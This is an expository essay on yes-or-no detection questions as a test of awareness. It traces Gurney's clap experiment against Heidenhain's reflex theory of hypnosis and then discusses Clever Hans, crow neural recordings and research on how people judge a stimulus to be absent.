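# Yes-or-no questions about a present or absent stimulus as a test of awareness

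## Gurney's clap experiment and the reflex theory of hypnotism

One of the simplest tests of awareness is to ask a yes-or-no question about whether a stimulus was present, when sometimes it was and sometimes it wasn't, and check the answers against the facts. Awareness here means being conscious of something, such as hearing a clap rather than merely reacting to it. In 1884 the English psychologist Edmund Gurney used such a question to argue that people under hypnosis are conscious. Researchers have since put similar questions to people with damage to the visual parts of the brain, patients under anaesthesia, sleepers and language models.

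Gurney was replying to a theory, held by several physiologists and doctors of the time, that a hypnotised person is a kind of automaton who moves, obeys and even talks without awareness. The best-known version of that theory came out of a stage show.

### Hansen's show and Heidenhain's experiments

In January 1880 the Danish hypnotist Carl Hansen began a run of performances in the German city of Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland). Hansen was among the most famous hypnotists in Europe, and Cecilia Riving notes in *Hypnotismens apostel* that international researchers have stressed his influence on medical hypnosis. He had volunteers stare at a glittering piece of cut glass, then moved his hands over their faces without touching them. He lightly closed their eyes and mouths and stroked their cheeks, after which they could open neither. A few more passes over the forehead put them into a state like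 sleep, in which they did whatever he told them. One might eat a raw potato as though it were a pear, or ride a chair in an imaginary horse race.

Rudolf Heidenhain, the professor of physiology at Breslau, thought these shows were nonsense when he first read about them. He changed his mind after Hansen performed before an assembly of sceptical doctors and hypnotised several of them. Heidenhain then learned to hypnotise people himself, mostly doctors and medical students, including his brother August. He lectured on the results on 19 January, a fortnight after Hansen's first performance. His *Hypnotism or Animal Magnetism* (1880) combines that lecture with further experiments he did with a colleague, Dr Grützner. He said he wanted to stop the public from concluding that Hansen controlled some unknown force.

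Heidenhain's central demonstrations concern imitation. When he clenched his fist in front of a hypnotised man, the man clenched his own, but when he did it behind the man's back, nothing happened. When he shut his mouth over the man's bent head so sharply that his teeth knocked together, the man copied him, but when he silently pulled a face, the man stayed still. Evidently the man had to see or hear a movement to copy it. Heidenhain accepted this, and described the hypnotised person as "an imitating automaton" that repeats whatever movements reach its eyes or ears.

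He denied that the man was conscious of seeing or hearing anything. He wrote of "unconscious perceptions", and admitted in a footnote that the phrase, taken literally, contradicts itself. He meant the physical changes a stimulus causes in the central nervous system, which would produce a perception if consciousness were present. His everyday example is a man walking down a street deep in thought, who steps around the passers-by without recognising any of them. Another example is piano playing. A child has to look at the note, think of the sound and the key, and then decide to move a finger. In a practised player, the sight of the note sets off the movement almost directly, and the steps in between are faint or missing.

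### How the reflex theory works

Heidenhain explained to his audience that a reflex is a movement that a stimulus produces through the nerves without the will. When a grain of sand touches the eye, for example, sensory nerves carry the irritation to the brain, nerve cells there pass it to a motor nerve, and the eyelid shuts. Heidenhain gave two reasons for thinking that the will plays no part in reflexes. Some cannot be produced at will, since nobody can narrow the pupil by trying. Others happen even when a person tries to stop them, such as a sneeze after a pinch of snuff.

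On Heidenhain's account, hypnosis turns much of a person's behaviour into something close to a reflex. He relied on the anatomy of his day, in which consciousness depended on the cortex, the grey outer layer of the brain. In ordinary conscious action, he thought, an impression passes through lower sensory centres to the cortex, crosses from its sensory areas to its motor areas, and travels down through lower motor centres to the muscles. Under hypnosis, the route up to the cortex is blocked, but the impression can still pass directly from the lower sensory centres to the lower motor centres. Heidenhain took the general plan of these routes from the physiologist David Ferrier but did not commit himself to the exact parts of the brain Ferrier had named.

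The same shutdown of the cortex was supposed to explain why the movements are compulsory. A waking person who thinks of raising an arm can raise it or not, because the cortex can hold a movement back as well as start one. When the cortex is shut down, nothing holds the movement back, and the unconscious impression "irresistibly brings it about".

Heidenhain first thought that the cortex failed because the arteries of the brain contracted and reduced its blood supply. He abandoned this idea after two checks. A colleague looked into the eyes of hypnotised subjects and found no marked narrowing of the vessels of the retina. And when Heidenhain gave his brother amyl nitrite, a drug that widens the arteries, his brother became more deeply hypnotised than before. Heidenhain then turned to inhibition, the power of some nerves to quiet the cells they act on, as the vagus nerve does when it slows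 the heart. He proposed that gentle, prolonged stimulation of the face, eyes or ears has a similar effect on the cells of the cortex.

The brother's response to amyl nitrite, which Heidenhain also found in one other subject, is decent evidence against the first idea but does little to support the second, which rests mostly on analogy. George Romanes, the British naturalist who wrote a preface for the English translation, complained of this. He remarked that no physiologist could have predicted any of the facts in the book from what was then known about inhibition.

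Some of the reported facts were doubtful. Heidenhain reported that certain subjects would repeat words spoken towards the back of the neck or the pit of the stomach, but stay silent when the same words were spoken into the ear. A present-day reader will suspect that these subjects had picked up what the experimenter expected of them. Contemporaries relied on Heidenhain's reputation. Romanes wrote that such statements would deserve dismissal if they came from an ordinary observer. A Professor Senator, a sceptic who was convinced after watching the experiments, told the Medical Society at Berlin that Heidenhain's name was a sufficient guarantee, according to *Professor Heidenhain's Views of Mesmerism as Reported by Professor Senator* (1880).

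### Obedience and answers to questions

A reflex theory can explain imitation more easily than obedience, because in imitation the stimulus and the response are so alike. In the first lecture, Heidenhain tried to reduce obedience to imitation. He argued that Hansen's volunteer chewed the potato because Hansen was making chewing noises, and that the volunteer had no idea what he had been told to do. Within weeks, this explanation no longer covered every case. August Heidenhain drank from a glass of ink when he was told to drink some beer. He also cut off his whiskers when told to, though he had spent a year growing them, and was furious when he woke.

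Heidenhain called this "automatism at command" and stretched the theory to cover it. An order normally calls up a conscious picture of the action, and the will lets that picture act on the muscles. In hypnosis, an unconscious picture acts on the muscles without the will. His best evidence was how literally subjects could obey. When he said "Show me your watch", the subject showed it. When he said that he would like to know the time and wished he had his watch, the subject did nothing. When he said "Go to the door", the subject walked a few paces in whatever direction he was facing, as if he had heard only "go". Heidenhain concluded that subjects in this state act "without any judgment concerning either the request or its fulfilment".

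This is a fair inference about the subjects who behaved in that way. In a third group of cases, however, Heidenhain talked people into vivid dreams and then conversed with them. A student who believed he was at a drinking party gave suitable answers to every question. Another, on an imaginary journey, gave correct directions to the railway station, got out at his home town and began talking to his father. Heidenhain conceded that when a hypnotised person answers a question, parts of the brain are certainly active that are inactive during mere imitation. He attributed the difference to a lighter degree of hypnosis, but still held that the dreaming subject's ideas and actions run their course without rational judgement or self-consciousness.

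He allowed that people in the slightest degrees of hypnosis know fairly well what is going on and do not have to copy what they see. The French physician Prosper Despine made a wider claim in *Étude scientifique sur le somnambulisme* (1880). The word "somnambulism" then covered both natural sleepwalking and the active, talking state that hypnotists could produce. Despine treated the acts of hypnotised people and sleepwalkers as automatic, however intelligent they looked. If he was right, a sensible answer from a hypnotised person is not evidence of consciousness.

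### The clap experiment

Before he studied hypnotism, Gurney read classics at Cambridge, gave up training in medicine and then in law, and wrote a large book on the psychology of music. In 1882 he helped to found the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated hypnotism along with telepathy and apparitions, and he headed its committee on mesmerism. *Edmund Gurney*, an article in the Society's own Psi Encyclopedia, describes him as the first Englishman to study hypnotism systematically since James Braid, the Manchester doctor who made it a medical subject in the 1840s. Gurney's usual subjects were healthy young working-class men, and G. A. Smith, a former stage performer, usually did the hypnotising.

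Gurney replied to the reflex theory in *The Problems of Hypnotism*, published in the journal *Mind* in October 1884. He first grants that when the answer to a question is obvious, a hypnotised person's "yes" may be automatic. Almost everyone who is asked "Can you hear me?" says "yes", and the word could follow the question by habit, much as a pianist's finger follows the note. Heidenhain had run into a similar difficulty when he asked people, once awake, about what had happened under hypnosis. If he asked whether they remembered doing a particular thing, they almost always said that they did, but if he asked what had happened, they usually said that they did not know.

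Gurney therefore changed the conditions so that the question no longer gave the answer away. He asked hypnotised subjects whether they heard a clap, with a faint clap on only some occasions. He reports that they said "yes" when there had been a clap and "no" when there had not.

Because the clap comes only sometimes, a subject who says "yes" out of habit will soon be wrong. Because it is faint, it is unlikely to startle a reply out of anyone, as a bang beside the ear might. Its faintness also makes the result count against Heidenhain's claim that the threshold of consciousness is extraordinarily high in hypnosis, so that impressions which would be vivid to a waking person fail to cross it. If he were right, a faint clap should be among the last things a deeply hypnotised person would notice. Heidenhain could still answer that the clap acts on the subject without his noticing it, as the sound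 of knocking teeth had done. But that sound had produced a snap of the jaw, a movement that always goes with it, whereas the word "yes" has no natural tie to a clap.

Psychologists now call this kind of task yes/no detection. A stimulus is present on some trials and absent on others, and the subject says whether it was there. A trial on which the question is asked without the stimulus is a catch trial. Gurney's question is also neutral, meaning that its wording does not favour either answer. In psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, "forced choice" usually refers to a different kind of task, although people sometimes use the term for any task with two permitted answers. In a two-interval forced choice version of Gurney's experiment, the clap would always come in one of two short periods, and the subject would have to say which.

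Gurney does not say how many people he tested in the clap experiment or how many times he asked the question. Someone who answers "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin will get three answers right in a row one time in eight, and ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. Without the counts, a reader cannot tell how much of the success could be luck, or whether Gurney left out a few mistakes he thought too minor to mention. The experiment is best read as an argument accompanied by a demonstration that would be easy to repeat, and the argument deserves attention whatever Gurney's own tally was.

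Gurney concluded only that some hypnotic acts are conscious. He therefore rejected Despine's view that all of them are unconscious, which is the view the clap experiment most directly contradicts. He accepted a reflex explanation for mimicry and simple obedience, so he had no need to dispute most of Heidenhain's demonstrations, such as the clenched fist, the snapping jaw, and the subject who walks because he has heard "go". The two men disagreed about hypnotised people who answer questions. Heidenhain had placed them in a lighter stage of hypnosis but still denied them rational judgement, whereas Gurney thought that their answers showed judgement.

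Gurney's other research supported the same conclusion. In experiments on post-hypnotic suggestion, in which the hypnotist gives the subject an instruction to carry out after waking, he distinguished an alert stage of hypnosis from a deeper one. He found that each stage had its own memories, which the subject could not recall in the other. Investigators in France, Germany and the United States confirmed his main findings on divided memory, though not the two stages. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, the divided memory seemed to imply that such a state is unconscious only in relation to the person's other states, not in itself. If so, a person who wakes and remembers nothing of a clap may still have heard it at the time.

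The argument from the clap itself starts from the fact that the question does not suggest its own answer. A subject who is right both when there is a clap and when there is not must therefore be judging each time whether there was one, whereas a reflexive reply would follow from the question or the noise through a fixed link. To judge that one hears a clap, or that one does not, is to be conscious. Some hypnotised people answer correctly in both cases, so they are conscious when they answer.

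## What separates a judgement from a reflexive reply

Gurney's argument depends on why a hypnotised man says "yes" after a clap. In full, it has five steps:

1. The subject says "yes" when there is a clap and "no" when there is not, though the question is always the same.
2. The question alone does not produce the "yes", because the same question also gets a "no".
3. The clap alone does not produce the "yes" either, because claps do not ordinarily make people say "yes".
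4. Something in the subject must therefore connect the question, the clap and the word.
5. What connects them is a judgement that there was a clap, which the word "yes" then reports.

The question can turn the subject's attention to sounds, and it prompts him to speak. But if the question is always the same, it cannot determine whether he says "yes" or "no".

The correct answer depends on the question as well as the clap. If the question had been "Was it quiet just now?", the correct answer after the same clap would have been "no".

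The last step is the easiest to attack because it assumes that only a judgement could make the connection. If a simpler mechanism could make it, the subject could answer just as accurately without judging, and Gurney's conclusion would not follow.

### From a startle to an answer

Some responses to sounds are simpler than Gurney's "yes". A man jumps when a door slams behind him, for example. This reflex is inborn, and it happens whether or not he wants it to.

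A hypnotised man who hears "Tuesday" and repeats it is doing something slightly more complicated than a reflex, since he had to learn to speak. But he is copying a sound, and he could do the same with a word in a language he does not know.

Obeying "go" takes more learning, because the word does not resemble walking. Still, the link between them is old and always leads to the same kind of movement, as when Heidenhain's subject set off without heading for the door.

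The reply to a leading question, such as "You heard that, didn't you?", can be meaningful and even true, but a compliant subject would also say "yes" if there had been no sound.

With a neutral question about a fact that varies, the right reply depends on both the question and the fact. An experimenter can make this dependence stricter than Gurney did by asking "Did you hear a clap?" on a random half of the occasions and "Was it quiet?" on the other half, with claps coming half the time for each question. "Yes" is then right after a clap for the first question and after silence for the second. If claps simply trigger "yes" in a subject and silence triggers "no", he will be right half the time, as he would be by guessing. The same is true if one question triggers "yes" and the other "no". To score higher, he has to combine what he was asked with what happened.

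Gurney's single question is a less demanding test. As long as the question stays the same, a subject could answer correctly every time if the clap were linked to "yes" and silence to "no". Gurney therefore has to argue that his subjects had no such link.

### Conditions for a neutral test

These cases suggest four conditions for a good test. The first is that the question should be neutral, in tone as much as in wording. "Did you hear the clap?" implies that there was one, so "Did you hear a clap or not?" is better.

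Whether the stimulus is present should also vary in a way the subject cannot predict. If a clap came on every second trial, he could get every answer right with his ears blocked by alternating "yes" and "no". The experimenter can avoid this by tossing a coin for each trial beforehand and following the resulting list.

The same list meets the third condition, that someone must know whether there was a clap without relying on the subject's word. A clap therefore makes a better test than a headache or a dream. The check is slightly imperfect because the list records claps, while the question is about hearing them. If a man says "no" after a clap too faint for him to hear, he is telling the truth, but the experimenter will score his answer as an error.

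The reply should not depend on one fixed movement. If "yes" always means raising the right hand, a sound might come to trigger that movement by reflex, as a grain of sand in the eye triggers a blink. The experimenter can ask for a word on one occasion and a nod on another. Better still, the experimenter can wait until the sound is over to tell the subject which movement means "yes", so that the subject cannot have started the movement on hearing the sound.

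### The sound-level meter and the trained animal

A sound-level meter turns air pressure on a microphone into a voltage. Suppose an engineer adds a circuit that compares the loudest reading of the last three seconds with a threshold, and a button marked "Did you hear a clap?" Pressing the button displays "yes" if the reading passed the threshold and "no" otherwise. In a quiet room, this device would pass Gurney's test and might well make fewer mistakes than a person. Hardly anyone would conclude that it was conscious of the clap.

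The meter is a counterexample to the last step of the argument. The engineer wired the clap to "yes" but could just as easily have wired it to "no", so a link can be arbitrary and still be fixed. Heidenhain's practised pianist is an earlier example, since a printed note has no natural link to a finger.

Training can make an animal respond correctly, as wiring does for the meter. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for pressing the left pedal when its trainer says "Well?" after a tone, and the right pedal when he says it after silence. With enough practice, the dog will press the correct pedal nearly every time without knowing what "Well?" means.

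Real animals can learn links of this sort, even with their voices. *Volitional control of vocalizations in corvid songbirds* reports that three carrion crows learned to call within three seconds of an arbitrary visual cue and to stay silent at another. The experimenters retrained two of them with the cue colours reversed.

The dog may be judging whether there was a tone, but its correct choices do not show this, because a trained link between tone and response would produce the same choices. Gurney needs a difference between his subjects and the dog. The obvious one is that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had ever rewarded these young men for saying "yes" after a clap.

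An experimenter could show this difference by giving a subject a new instruction, such as to say "apple" if there is a clap and "pear" if there is not. Someone who understands the instruction can follow it the first time, even though no earlier habit or training links the clap to the word "apple". The first few answers are the most valuable, because after several hundred, "apple" may follow the clap as automatically as the pianist's finger follows the note.

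The questioner can also test the same ability with new questions, such as whether the clap came before or after he coughed, whether there was one clap or two, or whether it was louder than the last. The meter has no display for any of these. An engineer could add one for each, but only by anticipating the question. A subject who can answer questions that nobody prepared him for must have retained some information about the clap and be able to use it as each question requires.

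The experimenter can also change the response rule, for example by announcing that "no" now means there was a clap. A person can adjust at once, while the meter needs rewiring and the dog needs retraining. In *Robust encoding of stimulus–response mapping by neurons in visual cortex*, Jonikaitis, Xia and Moore (2025) draw the same contrast between behaviour that relies on fixed associations and the ability to respond differently to the same stimulus.

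A reflex theorist could reply that following instructions is itself a habit, which people acquire throughout childhood. There is some truth in this, but the habit would have to be a general one of working out what happened and fitting the reply to whatever someone has asked. That is very close to what people ordinarily mean by judgement, so the theorist would have conceded most of what Gurney wanted. Whether such a judgement has to be conscious is a separate question.

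### Crows that learned the rule afterwards

Experimenters can't instruct a crow verbally, but they can withhold the response rule until the stimulus has gone. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) did this with two carrion crows while recording from single neurons.

A crow began each trial by holding its head still in front of a dark screen. In half the trials a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds, and in the other half the screen stayed black. The square was shown at one of five brightness levels. The crows almost always detected the two brightest and detected the two dimmest about half the time. In both kinds of trial, the screen was then dark for 2.5 seconds, after which a red or blue square signalled what the crow had to do to earn a food pellet or a mealworm.

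| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square appeared | Nod | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Nod |

The crows' task has the same structure as asking "Did you hear a clap?" and "Was it quiet?" in random order. A crow that nodded whenever it had seen a grey square would be right on only half of the trials, as would one that nodded at every red cue. The crows' near-perfect responses to the brightest squares show that they took into account both whether they had seen a square and the colour of the cue.

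The delay before the cue matters as much as the colours, because until the cue appeared, the crow could not know whether it would have to nod and so had no movement to prepare. Without this precaution, brain activity during the delay can be hard to interpret. Jonikaitis and colleagues recorded from a visual area of the brain in monkeys remembering a cue's location, and found that during the delay the neurons signalled the eye movement the task required, not the location itself.

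The crow recordings came from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that researchers often compare to the prefrontal cortex of mammals. The crucial comparison is between trials with equally dim squares where the crow later answered "yes" and those where it answered "no". Nieder and colleagues found that early activity mainly followed the brightness of the square, while later activity predicted the crow's answer.

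In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the same recordings and gave fuller figures. The two crows completed 22,447 and 18,548 trials. Of 480 recorded neurons, 262 responded differently when the crow detected a bright square than when it correctly indicated that there had been none, either around the time of the square, during the delay or in both periods. Of the 155 neurons that did so around the time of the square, 21 (14%) also fired differently for "yes" and "no" answers when the squares were equally dim. Of the 165 that did so during the delay, 47 (28%) also fired differently for the two answers to equally dim squares, 19 of them more before a "yes" and 28 more before a "no".

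The choice probability measures how well a neuron predicted the answer. It is the chance of correctly guessing from the neuron's firing rate which of two trials ended in "yes" and which in "no", so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. For the dim squares, the average during the delay was 0.64 for the "yes" neurons and 0.65 for the "no" neurons.

Those two figures partly reflect selection, since Wagener and Nieder chose these neurons because they distinguished "yes" from "no" on the same trials. Trials with no square provide a more independent check. On a few of them, the crow wrongly indicated "yes" (a false alarm), and Wagener and Nieder did not use these errors to choose the neurons. Here the averages were only 0.54 and 0.56. Both were significantly above chance, so the neurons did tend to follow the crow's answer even when no square appeared, but a single neuron predicted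 the answer on any one trial poorly.

Nieder and colleagues call their result an empirical marker of consciousness in birds. Güntürkün (2021) agrees in *The conscious crow*, arguing that scientists treat similar patterns in people and other primates as signs of conscious vision, so they should do the same for crows.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the crows are making a perceptual decision, not reporting an experience. They decide whether a square was there and act accordingly. The same faint stimulus can lead to either decision, so some brain activity must differ between the two cases. He notes that researchers have found similar activity in other species without claiming to have found consciousness. In his view, the coloured cue separates the decision from the movement but cannot show whether the decision involves experience.

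Gutfreund is right that the experiment does not settle whether the crows were conscious of the square. But he accepts that the design isolates a perceptual decision, which distinguishes the crows' responses from reflexive ones such as a startle or an echoed word. For 2.5 seconds, before a crow could know how to move, activity in its brain corresponded to whether it would indicate that there had been a square.

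The crows' performance does not fully distinguish them from the meter. They had learned both colour rules through long training, and an engineer could give the meter a memory that stores "sound" or "no sound" and a switch that reverses the display when a blue light comes on. Wagener and Nieder suggest that trial and error with rewards may have produced the neurons that signal the absence of a square. They cite a computer model in which cells with no initial preference gradually come to favour one category because chance variations in their firing coincide with rewarded choices. The crows have not shown that they can use what they remember in a way nobody has taught them, as a person does when he says "apple" for a clap.

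### Cues from the questioner

The clap may not have been the subject's only cue to the right answer, because Gurney's questioner could know when a clap was coming. If his voice or manner changed slightly on those occasions, the subject could have answered correctly without hearing any of the claps.

People who worked with hypnosis had good reason to worry that their expectations would shape subjects' responses. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James wrote that subjects often show "extraordinary perspicacity and subtlety of perception" about the hypnotist. He thought it was hard to keep them from discovering what the hypnotist expected, and for the same reason he attributed the stranger reflexes that Heidenhain reported to suggestion.

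James describes a hypnotised subject who seemed to read through the back of a book while the hypnotist looked at the open page. According to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who reported the case, the subject was reading the page's reflection in the hypnotist's cornea. James also says that a subject who ignores everyone but the hypnotist will often answer another person as soon as the hypnotist points at that person, even if he hides the gesture. It is hard to know how far to trust such stories. But if subjects could pick up even much more obvious signals, a questioner who knew the answer could spoil the clap experiment without meaning to.

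The best-known demonstration of such signals involved Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in the early 1900s for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed that he could read, count and do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this by showing Hans cards with numbers on them, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did.

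Pfungst alternated between the two kinds of test so that fatigue could not explain the failures. He also fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the horse reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Other questioners made similar movements, and so did Pfungst, but spectators who did not know what to look for never noticed his, even when they watched closely.

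Gurney's subjects had only two answers to choose between, so they would have needed even less help. A slight rise in the voice after a clap would have been enough. The same problem can arise today with dogs trained to indicate whether they smell drugs or explosives. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that handlers may unintentionally cue a dog to give its trained signal, which could lead to an improper search.

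The remedy is for the questioner not to know the answer. This is harder to arrange with claps than with number cards, because a questioner in the same room may hear the clap. He could block his ears while someone behind a screen claps or stays silent according to a list. That person needs to make the same movements on the silent occasions, in case the subject can hear a sleeve rustle. A recording of the question, identical every time, would replace the questioner. Researchers who put questions to unresponsive patients in brain scanners use neutral cues for a similar reason.

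A subject who relied on cues might still be making a judgement. He might notice the questioner's tone, realise that a "yes" was expected and say it, in which case he would be judging the questioner instead of the clap. James believed that hypnotised people really are conscious of such signs. But the tone might also trigger the word directly, much as the jerk of the head stopped the horse's hoof. If the questioner does not know the answer, neither explanation works, and correct answers must depend in some way on the clap.

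## The answer "no" and the perception of absence

Gurney thought that "no" was stronger evidence than "yes". A noise comes before each correct "yes", so a determined opponent can suppose that the noise set off the word. Nothing comes before a correct "no" except the question, and the opponent would have to hold that silence set it off. The argument has five steps:

1. When there is no clap, the subject says "no".
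2. The question alone does not produce the "no", because after a clap the same question gets a "yes".
3. A reflex needs a stimulus.
4. Silence is not a stimulus.
5. The "no" is therefore not a reflex, and the subject must have judged that there was no clap.

We have only Gurney's word for step 1, since he gave no counts. Step 3 follows from Heidenhain's own definition of a reflex. The other two premises have problems. Step 2 rules out a question that always produces "no", but not one that produces "no" unless a clap intervenes. Step 4 is false for some silences, because the end of a sound can itself have effects.

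### "No" as a default

The question is also a stimulus, and it can prompt a "no" out of habit. A traveller who crosses the same border every week says "no" to "Anything to declare?" without thinking about what is in his bags. A hypnotised subject might also say "no" out of habit when someone asks whether he heard something, and a clap might switch the answer to "yes". The sound-level meter works this way, since nothing in it responds to silence as such.

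Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes an older model of detection that shows how little a correct "no" can require. In this model a listener detects a fraction *d* of the claps. When she detects nothing, she guesses "yes" on a fraction *g* of the trials and says "no" on the rest. Her rates of correct answers are:

- after a clap: *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*
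- after silence: 1 − *g*

The second line does not include *d*, the quality of her hearing. A deaf man who never guesses "yes" has a *g* of zero, so he is right on every silent trial. Most psychologists have dropped this model because even very weak stimuli can leave graded impressions, but the deaf man would still be right on every silent trial under any other model.

A "no" is evidence of awareness only because the same person says "yes" after claps. A reflex theorist can explain both answers with one learned link, from the clap to "yes", and a habit of saying "no" otherwise. This explanation does not require a second reflex triggered by silence, which Gurney thought his opponent needed.

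If the clap might come at any time, answering "no" by default also requires a way to decide when to stop waiting. Mazor, Moran and Press (2025), in *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, mention the rule of answering "absent" if no sign of the stimulus has appeared within a fixed time. A simple timer could determine when that time is up.

### The miller who wakes when the mill stops

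In one of Heidenhain's examples, silence does seem to trigger a response. A miller sleeps through the clatter of his mill but wakes as soon as it stops. Heidenhain used this example, along with that of a mother who sleeps through loud noises but wakes at her child's slightest cry, to show that people can keep their attention on one thing even in sleep. He was not discussing answers to questions, but a critic of Gurney could still argue that if silence can wake a man, perhaps it can also make him say "no".

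The miller wakes because the signals from his ears change after hours of staying much the same. A circuit that compares the loudness now with the loudness a second ago would register the end of the clatter as easily as its beginning, but it would register nothing in a room that was quiet before the trial and stays quiet. Unbroken silence is also the same from one moment to the next, so it cannot explain why the "no" comes when it does. Only the question can explain that, so the critic is back to explaining the "no" as a default answer. The miller's case does suggest checking that no fan or recorder switches off on the silent trials only, because the subject could react to the end of that sound.

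The miller might also wake because he expects the clatter. The philosopher Anna Farennikova holds that people can perceive an absence directly, as a mismatch between what they expect and what reaches their senses. In her example, someone returns to a café table and sees at once that a laptop is gone. Mazor replies by adding a waiter who is standing in front of the table. The owner still can't see the laptop, but does not conclude that it is gone, because the waiter may be hiding it. Besides an expectation and a mismatch, the owner needs to assume that the laptop would be visible if it were there.

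### Three ways to arrive at "no"

A listener can reach the answer "no" in at least three ways. It may be her default, the answer she gives unless something stops her. She may have some impression of how clap-like the last few seconds were, but one that falls short of her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before she says "yes". Or she may have heard nothing and know that she would have heard a clap if there had been one, which can be called an informed "no". A "no" based on weak evidence is already a decision about what happened, but only an informed "no" draws on what the listener knows about her own hearing.

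Mazor illustrates the informed "no" with a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none. Then he wonders whether his nose is working, so he sniffs a mandarin. He can smell it, and he becomes surer that there are no durians. He has learned only about his nose, not about the shop's stock, but he needed to know that his nose was working before he could draw a conclusion from smelling nothing.

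The linguist Benoît de Cornulier put the same idea into a definition. On one reading, John knows whether something is so if he would know it when it was so, and also knows that he would. The second condition lets John know when the thing is absent. This gives Gurney some support. A subject only has to hear the clap to say "yes", but to give an informed "no" he has to know something about himself, namely that he would have heard a clap.

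People seem to reason in this way about memory. Mazor cites experiments in which people studied a list of names and later had to say which had been on it. They were more confident that their own name was missing than that other names were, presumably because they knew they would have remembered it. In other experiments, Strack and colleagues led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to believe the opposite. The first group became more willing to say that a common word had not been on the list, and the second became more willing to say this of rare words. A fixed default cannot explain this, because the groups differed only in what they believed about memory.

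Mazor and Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, tested whether people learn by trial and error how long to wait before they say "no", as a believer in defaults could argue. They looked at the first answer people gave in a visual search. Some people looked for a red dot among blue dots, where it would stand out immediately, and others looked for it among blue dots and red squares, where they would have to hunt. The first four displays contained no red dot. On the first display, people in the easy search said "absent" quickly, however many items there were, while people in the hard search took longer, especially when there were more items. They couldn't yet have learned a waiting time from the task, so they must have started with some expectation of how easily they would find the dot.

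That expectation can be wrong. People notice an upside-down or mirrored letter among normal ones at once, yet when they are looking for one, they search the whole display before saying it is absent. People can also use what they know about their own perception even if they can't state it. Mazor points out, for example, that they can act on the fact that an odd colour stands out without being able to report that it does.

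### How well people know when their "no" is right

If "no" depends on an extra piece of knowledge, people may find it harder to tell when that answer is correct. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, compared "no" with three other answers. They tested 46 people in a brain scanner and kept the 35 who met preset criteria. On each trial, a patch of visual noise appeared for 33 milliseconds. In the detection task, half the patches also contained a faint striped pattern, and people said whether it was there. In the discrimination task, every patch contained stripes, and people said which way they tilted. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

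The experimenters adjusted the two tasks to be equally hard, and people scored 75% in detection and 76% in discrimination. They answered "yes" slightly faster than "no" (850 versus 896 milliseconds), and gave the highest confidence rating to 46% of their "yes" answers but only 26% of their "no" answers.

The more telling measure is insight, or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. People had clearly less insight into "no" answers than into "yes" answers. They also had less insight into "no" answers than into the two discrimination answers, which did not differ from each other, even though they were about as accurate in both tasks.

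The scans seemed to show that parts of the brain, including an area at the very front, handled confidence differently in detection than in discrimination. Mazor, Gong and Fleming (2023) tried to replicate this in *Re-evaluating frontopolar and temporoparietal contributions to detection and discrimination confidence*, a preregistered study that again had 35 participants after exclusions. They found the weaker insight into "no" answers again, but not the difference in brain activity.

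A third task in the 2023 experiment complicates the interpretation. People said whether a clearly visible pattern was vertical or tilted. The vertical patterns were all alike, but the tilted ones leaned by varying amounts. People had more insight into their "tilted" answers than their "vertical" ones, although something was present on every trial. A large tilt gives overwhelming evidence for "tilted", while no pattern can give equally strong evidence for "vertical". Presence and absence differ in the same way, because a stimulus sometimes makes a strong impression and an absence never does. We should therefore expect poor insight into "no" even if people who give that answer are only reporting weak evidence and never consider how good their senses are.

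Experiments on attention come closer to isolating the informed "no". Mazor reports that the gap in insight shrinks or reverses when people miss a stimulus because their attention is elsewhere, rather than because the stimulus is faint. People can often notice that their attention has lapsed, but they may be unable to tell that a signal was too weak. On this explanation, they trust a "no" more when they know they were paying attention.

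### Looking for a letter behind a cover

Mazor, Moran and Press tested this kind of knowledge more directly by changing how easily people could see the target and letting them see the change. They recruited about 250 people online for each of three experiments. People watched flickering visual noise and said whether it contained a particular letter, which it did on half the trials. Black pixels or rows of pixels covered a small part of the display on some trials and a larger part on others. When there is no letter, extra covering changes only how likely the viewer would have been to see one if there had been one.

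The experimenters worked out what an ideal viewer should do if she relies only on a sensor that fires more often when the letter is there. In their illustration, the sensor fires at 20% of moments when the letter is present and 5% when it is absent. Each firing therefore multiplies the odds that the letter is present by four. A moment without firing multiplies the odds that it is absent by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80), so it takes about eight such moments to cancel one firing. If a cover reduces both rates to 60% of what they were, a firing still multiplies the odds of presence by four, but it takes about fourteen moments without firing to cancel it. A viewer who knows about the cover should therefore treat the lack of any sign of a letter as weaker evidence of absence, while a viewer who follows a fixed rule will give it the same weight as before.

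In the second experiment, people rated their confidence as a probability of being right, from 0.5 to 1. When they correctly answered "absent", their average confidence fell from 0.87 with two rows covered to 0.83 with six. False alarms rose from 13% to 15%. In the third experiment, two displays beside the main one always contained the letter, with the same rows covered, so that people could see what a partly hidden letter would look like. False alarms rose from 19% to 23%. A viewer with a fixed rule should have made fewer false alarms when more rows were covered, since a bigger cover also hides more of the chance patterns that resemble the letter. The first experiment, which covered only 5% or 15% of the pixels, in scattered positions, found no reliable change.

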